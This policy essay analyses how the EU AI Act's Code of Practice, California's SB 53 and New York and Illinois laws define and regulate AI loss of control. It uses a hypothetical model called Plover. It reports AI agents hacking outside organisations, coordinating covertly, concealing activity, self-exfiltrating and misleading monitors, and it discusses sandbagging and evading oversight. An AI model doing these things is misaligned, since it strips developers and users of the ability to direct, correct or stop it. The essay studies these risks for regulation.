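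After release, Arden monitors the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it (Measure 3.5). Arden must update the report if something, such as a near miss or a new tool, undermines the explanation in it. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months. Under Measure 10.2, Arden need only publish summaries of the framework and the report, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

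### From the drafts to the final text

The drafters took nine months and published three drafts before the final version. The first draft, from November 2024, treated automated AI research as a separate systemic risk. The final text instead lists autonomously creating or improving AI as one source of loss of control. This makes sense for control, but a company could also automate its research under full human control, and the Code no longer has a separate heading for the dangers of doing so.

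The definition also became more concrete. The third draft, from March 2025, described an inability to oversee and control autonomous models. The final text names the three abilities and does not limit the risk to autonomous models. A tester can check whether engineers can redirect, retrain and switch off a model, but the word "control" alone gives little indication of what to test.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final version of the chapter has ten. The third draft also left out key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders a fixed measure of how well a company was fulfilling its commitments, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office therefore depends heavily on what companies report about themselves.

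### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A year earlier, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported about 26 initial signatories. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers loss of control, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

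Meta refused outright to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it was published, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the chapter affects. Many signatories have no systemic-risk model, and the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties in Article 55. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties if it places a systemic-risk model on the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it must then demonstrate compliance by other means. The company could write its own procedure for loss of control and would not be bound by the Code's list of four risks, but if it did not assess a risk mentioned in recital 110, it would have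 to explain why to the AI Office.

Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are under EU investigation over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

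### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers loss of control, cybersecurity, CBRN risks and harmful manipulation. It is still based on the older Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and was updated in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

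That 2025 edition treated the four risks differently, setting thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In cybersecurity, a model could reach it by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In self-improvement, a model reached it if its effect resembled giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

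The Code lists self-improvement among its sources of risk, but it differs from loss of control, since a model could speed up research enormously and still obey every instruction. Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and replicating without permission come much closer to the Code's definition. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated these only as "research categories", which OpenAI studied without setting fixed thresholds. That would not satisfy the Code, because Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for loss of control itself.

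The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to the Code's definition. It contained two levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight. A model reached the lower level when the company could no longer rule out, without further safeguards, that the model might significantly undermine human control. Google called its approach to this risk exploratory. The lower level depends on what the company knows as much as on what the model can do, so two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached that level.

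The biological thresholds also depend on judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help. But a company can give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The Code lists such studies as an example of an evaluation method. Loss of control has no equally obvious comparison. Companies can measure whether a model is able to evade a particular monitor, and they will probably base their tiers on such tests. But these tests don't show how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to evade one.

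### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code requires a company to have tiers but does not set their thresholds. Arden's top tier starts at a success rate of 30% against the monitor. A competitor could use the same test and start its top tier at 70%. Both sets of tiers are measurable, but a model that scored 50% would need the strictest safeguards at Arden, while the competitor could release the same model with fewer. The companies also choose the test, estimate the risk and decide whether to proceed, and they lose money if they decide not to.

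Competition makes this worse because some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a provider to consider going further if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office insisted at a meeting with signatories in July 2026 that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The tiers would offer little protection if every company could lower its standard to that of the least careful one.

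The chapter's Chairs and Vice-Chairs did not directly answer this objection in their statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

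The Code partly answers this objection. A company must describe and justify its tiers, and show how they ensure that the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). The tiers must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office has grounds to challenge a top tier that starts at 70%. External evaluators and the samples in the Model Report give the Office some evidence that does not rely on the company's conclusions.

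There is also a reasonable case against setting the numbers centrally. The Chairs warned that the Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover hundreds of models, up from a handful at first. A fixed score on a loss-of-control test would probably become outdated even faster, and developers would have a reason to train their models to pass the test.

This argument is a reason for flexible thresholds, but not for letting each company set its own. The AI Office could publish a minimum for all signatories and revise it regularly, much as the Chairs proposed for the whole chapter. Without a minimum, a framework can contain every element specified in the Code and still permit too much risk. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, released a sample framework that was based mainly on the chapter and included a section on risk tiers, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced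 risks to acceptable levels.

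## Evading control in California's SB 53 and later state laws

California's SB 53 covers models that evade control only where this could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The statute calls this danger a "catastrophic risk", and most of what a developer must write, publish and report depends on this definition. The EU's Code of Practice sets no such harm threshold for when a company must assess loss of control.

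### The definition

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It is the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms because of the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

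- (A) gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- (C) evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

Under the statute, a catastrophic risk requires both the conduct and the harm, so evading control counts only if mass harm could result. Some summaries separate the two. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk.

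The statute sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Suppose that Arden, the invented developer of Plover, estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that the model will escape its control and cause a blackout that kills 200 people. Most people would call that risk material. Arden could reasonably argue that a 1 in 10 million chance isn't, but the statute doesn't settle the cases in between. New York's original bill set a narrower test, as Future of Privacy Forum notes, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1 in 100 chance would hardly meet that test, but it can still be foreseeable and material.

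A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being its only or main cause. If Plover solves the one step in making a nerve agent that a terrorist group couldn't solve, and the group does the rest itself, Plover has probably contributed materially. It probably hasn't if it only confirmed a solution the group had already found. The definition covers storage as well as use, so a company must also consider what thieves could do with weights it has never released.

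Deaths and serious injuries seem to count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property damage is counted separately, so an incident with 40 deaths, no injuries and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, which probably includes bank balances and data. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the bill became stricter in this respect before it passed.

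The phrase "single incident" may be the hardest to apply to software. Imagine that 10,000 agents running on Plover each steal $150,000 over six months, totaling $1.5 billion. If the agents coordinated, this looks like one incident. If they worked for unconnected customers and shared only a flaw in the model, a company could argue that there were 10,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. The statute doesn't define "incident", even though many copies failing in the same way is one of the more obvious ways a widely used model could cause great harm.

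### Conduct that nobody oversees

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, whereas SB 53 uses the absence of oversight only as part of its definition of the second kind of conduct. Under that definition, a large developer's safety framework must address unsupervised attacks and crimes that could cause mass harm. The definition doesn't require anyone to appoint an overseer, and leaving Plover unsupervised doesn't by itself breach SB 53.

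As a result, supervision can take an attack out of this category. If a gang directs Plover through every step of an attack on a water utility and 60 people die, the attack doesn't fall under (B), because the model had meaningful human supervision, even though the supervisors were criminals. The law doesn't define "meaningful." A hacker who checks each command before it runs has supervised Plover, while one who gives it a target and leaves it to run probably hasn't. One who reads an hourly summary is somewhere in between.

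Because the statute compares a model's conduct with a human's, a court does not have to decide whether a model can commit a crime. But murder and theft normally depend on what the offender intended, and the statute gives no guidance on how to find intention in a model. For example, a human who sent money to the wrong accounts after misreading a spreadsheet would be careless rather than a thief, and an agent could make the same mistake. This problem does not arise for cyberattacks, which the statute covers without the comparison with a human.

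### Control by the developer or the user

The codified definitions, which Counsel Stack publishes, cover "affiliate" and "model weight" but not "control" or "user". When a bank employee gives instructions to an agent that a software firm built on Plover, the user could be the employee, the bank or the software firm. Even a thief who runs stolen weights is a user in the ordinary sense. "Evading" probably excludes a malfunction, since few people would describe a frozen program as evading anyone, but the statute doesn't specify this either.

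Because of the word "or", a model counts as evading control if it evades the control of either its developer or its user. On a literal reading, every conflict between the two therefore ends in an evasion, whatever the model does. Suppose a customer orders Plover to write a computer virus. If Plover refuses because its developer, Arden, trained it to, it has followed Arden's rules but evaded its user's control. If it writes the virus, it has done what its user wanted but has arguably evaded Arden's control.

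A more sensible reading would tie control to the authority each party has. Arden sets the limits within which Plover may work, and users direct Plover within those limits. Plover would then not be evading control when it refuses a user because of one of Arden's limits, but it would be when it ignores a user's ordinary command to stop. A court could adopt this reading because the act says it should be construed liberally to serve its purposes, but the text doesn't rank the developer above the user.

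The ranking could matter in an emergency. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant tells Plover to vent gas from a tank. Plover refuses because Arden's rules forbid it to release toxic gas without a second person's approval, and the tank explodes and seriously injures 60 people. On the literal reading, the model evaded its user's control and mass harm followed. On the other reading, Plover stayed under control and Arden wrote a bad rule. The second reading seems to me to describe what went wrong more accurately, but it would exclude the accident from the definition.

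The definition leaves out four things:

- **Public information:** a risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A recipe in a published textbook is a clear case. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers instructions that Plover pieces together from 40 separate articles.
- **Federal activity:** lawful activity of the federal government is excluded, but a state police force or a foreign army gets no such exemption.
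- **Other software:** harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it.
- **Share prices:** a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a market crash that wipes $50 billion off share prices would not meet the threshold on that basis.

### What the definition triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large frontier developer's safety framework has to cover. The law defines the framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and requires it to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must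 review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to follow the framework turns a company's published promises into legal obligations. If Arden's framework commits it to withhold any model that gets past its monitor in more than 30% of tests, releasing one that does so in 40% would be a violation. But Arden did not have to make that promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could say it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group also points out that the law does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

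The example of a company that does nothing may go too far, since a document without any protocols would hardly fit the statute's definition of a framework. But weak protocols would fit it, and the group's broader point holds because SB 53 sets no minimum standard, and a company can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework with reasons for the change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far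 as those concerns permit.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that this rule gives companies a reason to avoid the subject altogether. Another replied that the law requires them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. That reply addresses the worry for large developers' official documents, but not for interviews and blog posts, where silence is still the safest course, or for smaller frontier developers, whose reports need not mention catastrophic risk.

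A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties apply to them.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (the events that a developer must report). A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models rather than frontier models, so an employee of Arden could also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

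The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the harm threshold still applies. An employee who believes a model could injure 30 people would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, unless the developer had also violated SB 53. Companies that evaluate models for a developer get no protection from retaliation.

### The definition in New York and Illinois

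New York's RAISE Act originally used a different term for the harms it covered. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law replaced it with "catastrophic risk", whose definition requires a single incident and refers to evading developer or user control. The definition and its exclusions in the amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's almost word for word, so New York's law has the same uncertainty over "control" and "user".

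The amendment removed a ban from the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025. That bill barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised it as an improvement on SB 53. The amended article requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" the ten subjects, where California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use those words against a vague framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower protections.

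Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition and the same ten subjects, with New York's maximum penalties. Its protections for covered employees are similar to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its anonymous internal channel with monthly updates as an improvement on California's approach, but SB 53 contains the same requirement.

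Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them in response to opposition.

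The Illinois audit checks whether a company has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. It should therefore reveal whether a company has failed to follow its framework, but it is less likely to reveal that the framework was too weak, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The European and Californian definitions side by side

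| | EU Code of Practice: loss of control | SB 53: catastrophic risk from evading control |
|---|---|---|
| Central element | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades control and mass harm follows |
| Whose control | "Humans", without further detail | The frontier developer's or the user's |
| Harm | No fixed amount, although a systemic risk under the AI Act must have a significant impact on the Union market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
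| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Main consequence | The company must assess the risk, define measurable tiers and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | A large developer must publish its approach to the risk and follow it |

Both definitions describe risks rather than events, so a developer has to consider them before anything has happened. Three hypothetical cases show where the definitions differ.

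In the first case, Plover copies its weights to a rented server and does nothing more. Arden cannot shut down a copy it doesn't know about, so the case fits the Code's definition. Under SB 53, Plover has evaded its developer's control, but the only damage is the cost of the server. The escape could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because a model that has escaped once may escape again and do something worse. Arden would have to judge whether that risk is foreseeable and material, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cited an experiment much like this case as an early sign that AI can evade human oversight. In that experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself to the new version's computer.

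In the second case, an agent running on Plover manages payments for a bank. One night, with nobody watching, it moves $1.2 billion from customers' accounts to accounts it has opened elsewhere. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk of this, because the loss exceeds $1 billion and the act would be theft if a human did it on purpose. The risk would not be covered if the loss were only $900 million. The statute doesn't specify when to measure the loss, so it is unclear whether the risk would still be covered if the bank recovered $300 million the next morning.

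Under the Code, the amount stolen matters less than whether people could still direct and stop the agent. If Plover ignored the bank's instructions and blocked attempts to switch it off, the case fits the definition of loss of control well. If Plover obeyed a criminal who ordered the theft, a human was directing the model throughout, so the case fits better under the Code's risk of large-scale cyber-attacks. SB 53 could cover both cases, the second only if the criminal did not meaningfully supervise the theft.

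In the third case, a model obeys its user against its developer. A customer tells Plover to disable the monitoring that Arden built into the service, and Plover does so. The customer can still direct the model and stop it at any time, so it is doubtful whether "humans" have lost control in the Code's sense, although the Code lists evading oversight as a source of risk. SB 53 is clearer on this point, because evading the developer's control is enough. If the customer then supervises every step of an attack on a water utility that kills 60 people, (C) could apply even though (B) does not. If the customer uses the unmonitored model for something less deadly, SB 53's definition doesn't cover the case.

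### Arguments about the harm threshold

The threshold is high partly because experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Limiting the law to extreme harms reduces the damage from acting too early. Other laws already deal with theft, injury and defective products, and SB 53 expressly leaves the duties under those laws in place.

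The mass-harm threshold also makes up for the vague wording of the third kind of conduct. If evading a user's control were enough on its own, a company might have to treat every refusal to write a virus as a catastrophic risk. The threshold excludes nearly all such cases without anyone having to define control.

But the threshold works less well for loss of control than for weapons. One can roughly estimate how many people a nerve agent could kill, but the harm from an escaped model depends on what it does next, which its developer may not know. A company that has to estimate this harm before it treats an escape as serious can justify almost any estimate.

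A definition based on mass harm is also in tension with the law's purpose of generating evidence, because it gives companies a reason to leave small, harmless escapes out of their risk assessments. Such escapes are probably the best evidence available before a large one. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

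The arguments for the threshold are strongest where duties are expensive or penalties are high, and much weaker for disclosure, which costs a company little. California could keep the threshold for weapons and crimes and still require large developers to disclose any case in which a model deliberately got around its developer's controls outside a test. It would need to define "control", but could reasonably start with the Code's list of abilities to direct, modify and shut down a model.

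## Tool or possible adversary: what each rule assumes about AI

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both call for developers to consider that a model might evade control. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, Articles 14 and 26, contain nothing similar. The oversight duties therefore seem to treat AI as a tool whose errors an attentive person can catch, while the loss-of-control provisions seem to treat it as something that might work against the people in charge. The wording of the rules mostly supports this reading.

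### A tool that makes mistakes

Recital 27 of the AI Act lists seven non-binding ethical principles, taken from guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group published in 2019. Under the principle of human agency and oversight, people should develop and use AI systems as "a tool that serves people", and the systems should function in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. This sets a standard for how people should build AI, which a system that worked against its users would fail to meet. It doesn't show that the legislators thought such a system was impossible.

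Article 14 is binding, and its wording also fits a tool. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which are the kinds of problems machines have. The only tendency the article names is a human one, automation bias, which means trusting a system's output too much. A careless user can do this even with a spreadsheet, which does nothing to win trust.

The adversary in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is an outsider. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient to errors and faults, and to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err). Article 15 clearly applies if an applicant hides text in a CV that instructs the Dutch firm's recruitment tool to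 rank it first. But no third party is involved if the tool gives recruiters a false explanation of its own ranking, so the article covers that problem only as an inaccuracy or a fault.

The oversight rules could still apply to a deceptive system. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, whatever the obstacle. A provider that sells a system which misleads its overseers probably breaches the article, whether the cause is a bug or something closer to deception. But a company that tests only for malfunctions may not find deception.

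### A model that works against its developer

The Code of Practice tells companies to look for more than malfunctions. The propensities it lists include resistance to goal modification, a tendency to manipulate or deceive, "colluding" with other AI models, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have. "Lawlessness" is not a word people would use for an ordinary tool. The Code goes further by counting AI models among insider threats, which it defines mainly as "hostile operations".

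However, the same list contains ordinary faults of a tool, such as discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. The drafters also put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, perhaps to avoid implying that models do these things the way humans do.

SB 53 contains the most openly adversarial phrase. It requires frontier developers to report incidents in which a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the behaviour occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

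The phrase protects only the frontier developer. The clause could apply if Plover deceived Arden's engineers about what it was doing, but not if it deceived the French retailer's recruiters, even though the recruiters would have far less chance of noticing.

The claim is therefore right about emphasis, but the division is not strict, because a deceptive system can breach the oversight rules and the Code also covers plain unreliability. In practice, Arden must investigate whether Plover tends to deceive people, while the Dutch firm and the retailer can concentrate on whether the recruitment tool works.

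### An argument for having both kinds of rules

If models can mislead the people who oversee them, there is a simple argument against relying on those people alone:

1. Oversight works only if the overseer can see what matters.
2. It works only if the system does not shape what the overseer sees.
3. Some frontier models may fail the second condition.
4. Oversight by users therefore cannot stand in for duties on the model.

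One can object to each of these steps.

### Control without seeing

People control many things without seeing what happens inside them, so the first premise is too broad. It applies to oversight that depends on catching errors, but not to restrictions that make errors less harmful. For example, a bank can limit an AI agent to payments of €5,000 a day, and the limit works even if nobody at the bank understands the agent.

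This objection is much stronger for payments than for recruitment, which has no check comparable to counting a till. The retailer can find out that it hired a bad store manager, but it will never find out how good the rejected applicants would have been. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In such cases, the overseer has to recognise a mistake when reviewing the decision, because no later event will reveal it.

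### Independent evidence

Taken literally, the second premise is also too strong, because every tool shapes what its user sees. The retailer bought its ranking tool to put some applicants at the top of the screen and others on page 15. Oversight becomes unreliable when the system can hide its own faults and the overseer has no independent evidence of them. Recruiters have such evidence if they read the CV, but not if they read only the tool's explanation of the score.

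A company could also use a second program to check the first, but this helps only if the second doesn't rely on the first one's account. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. It found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the most worrying case, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards would have caught it, so monitors can still be useful if companies choose them carefully.

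Article 14 provides a legal answer to the second premise. Paragraph 3 scales oversight to a system's autonomy, so an agent that rejects applicants without human approval needs stronger oversight than a tool that only ranks them. If no measure would make oversight effective, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market. The oversight duty could therefore keep a misleading model out of high-risk uses, even though it does not mention deception.

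Autonomy and honesty are different properties. The recruitment tool has very little autonomy, because a human takes every decision, but it could still mislead that human 400 times in a row. A self-driving floor cleaner has a good deal of autonomy but almost no means of misleading anyone. Paragraph 3 also mentions risks, which could include a tendency to mislead, but the Dutch firm can adjust its measures to that tendency only if it knows about it, and Plover's behaviour in one recruitment product may not reveal it.

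### Whether any model is an adversary

The third premise is the most disputed, since many people reject the idea of AI as an adversary. The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to visions of the future that treat it as "akin to a separate species". Its thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of this thesis, summarises it as a view in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs.

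If they are right, an agent that gets out of control is more like a machine without a safety guard than an enemy. It can still be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Anthropic's first account of its incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), supported this view. It described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, while alignment concerns the model's own aims. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic argued that the models therefore treated real targets as part of the exercise, and it saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

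In September, Anthropic revised this account. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The company also wrote that it should not have relied on its models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

This correction is some of the best evidence against relying on users. Anthropic had the models' written reasoning and its own experts, yet at first it gave too much weight to the models' accounts of themselves. A retailer would usually have less information and less time.

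A configuration error also cannot explain every case. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI used stronger language about the incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. Some agents also explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their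 activity, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, and the second condition rules out concealment.

But OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. The monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had covered those tests. This fits the view of many security practitioners, who attribute the incidents mainly to poor precautions.

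Other sceptics object to the word "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but is still concerned because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

Kapoor and Narayanan took a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they also think controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will require research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run. This brings them closer to their critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*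 calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but says Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

### How strong the evidence is

Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents. Both companies' models were running with reduced safeguards and had been told to break into something, which is an unusual task. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

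That last finding is reassuring for ChatGPT users but less so for the French retailer, because the Dutch firm supplies its own software and instructions, and nobody knows in advance whether they will have the same effect.

The problem also seems wider than a few badly run security tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, present case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. Anthropic reports that its newer models take harmful actions less often in a simulated version of its worst incident, but still at concerning rates. Its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

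Overseers may also find newer models harder to monitor. Anthropic writes that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. The European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission is still gathering information, so its questions do not show that the reports are true.

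The third premise is only that some frontier models *may* shape what their overseers see. The evidence is strong enough to support that, but it does not show that any model has secret long-term aims. The argument doesn't depend on such aims, because a model whose reasoning is biased towards finishing its task can mislead an overseer just as badly as one plotting against its developer, and Anthropic's monitor would have been wrong in either case.

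A rule can also prepare for models to behave like adversaries without calling them adversaries. A charity that requires two signatures on every cheque over €1,000 isn't accusing its treasurer of theft. The Code's treatment of models as possible insider threats can be read the same way. Someone who believes AI is a normal technology could support it for the same reason they support locks on a server room.

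### From the premises to duties on developers

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if developers can deal with a misleading model in ways that users cannot. This is plausible, since Arden can compare Plover's behaviour across thousands of tasks, study its reasoning and retrain it, while the retailer sees one product doing one job. But developers can be misled too, as Anthropic was. The argument therefore shows that oversight by users is not enough, but leaves open whether oversight by developers would be.

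Some people accept that models can misbehave but oppose special rules for their developers. In their May 2026 newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan warned against "extraordinary" government interventions to prevent AI misuse and argued for making society more resilient instead. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government processes.

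Loss-of-control duties meet these criteria fairly well. They are partly precautionary, but they apply to the company whose own model might escape, rather than to a toolmaker whose customer commits a crime. The EU and California adopted their laws through ordinary legislation, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how the companies govern themselves.

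The remaining disagreement is mostly about which duties matter most. People who see the 2026 incidents as security failures would first make Arden isolate its test environments and restrict Plover's internet access, while those who see them as alignment failures would put more effort into finding out why Plover ignores limits. The Code requires companies to consider both, which seems sensible while the cause is in dispute. Isolation works regardless of why a model misbehaves, so it is the better place to start.

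Duties on the model cannot replace oversight by users either. Plover could be honest and still rank applicants badly, for instance because the Dutch firm told it to favor years of experience when the French retailer needs people who can manage a team. Arden's tests would not reveal this, but a recruiter who knows the job might notice it.

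## The stop-button requirement and systems that may resist interruption

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, also requires providers to enable overseers to intervene in a high-risk system's operation or to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state".

A person can intervene without stopping the whole system. For example, a recruiter might pause one vacancy while the tool keeps ranking applicants for the others. The clause joins intervening and stopping with "or", and the whole paragraph applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider of a simple system might argue that it doesn't need a way to stop the system completely. AESIA reads the clause more strictly in its guide to Article 14 and wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate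 deactivation, whether people approve each action beforehand or only review it afterwards.

The phrase "a similar procedure" allows for software without a physical button. For example, a retailer could cut off a tool's access to the applicant database, provided this reliably stops the tool.

### From machinery to software

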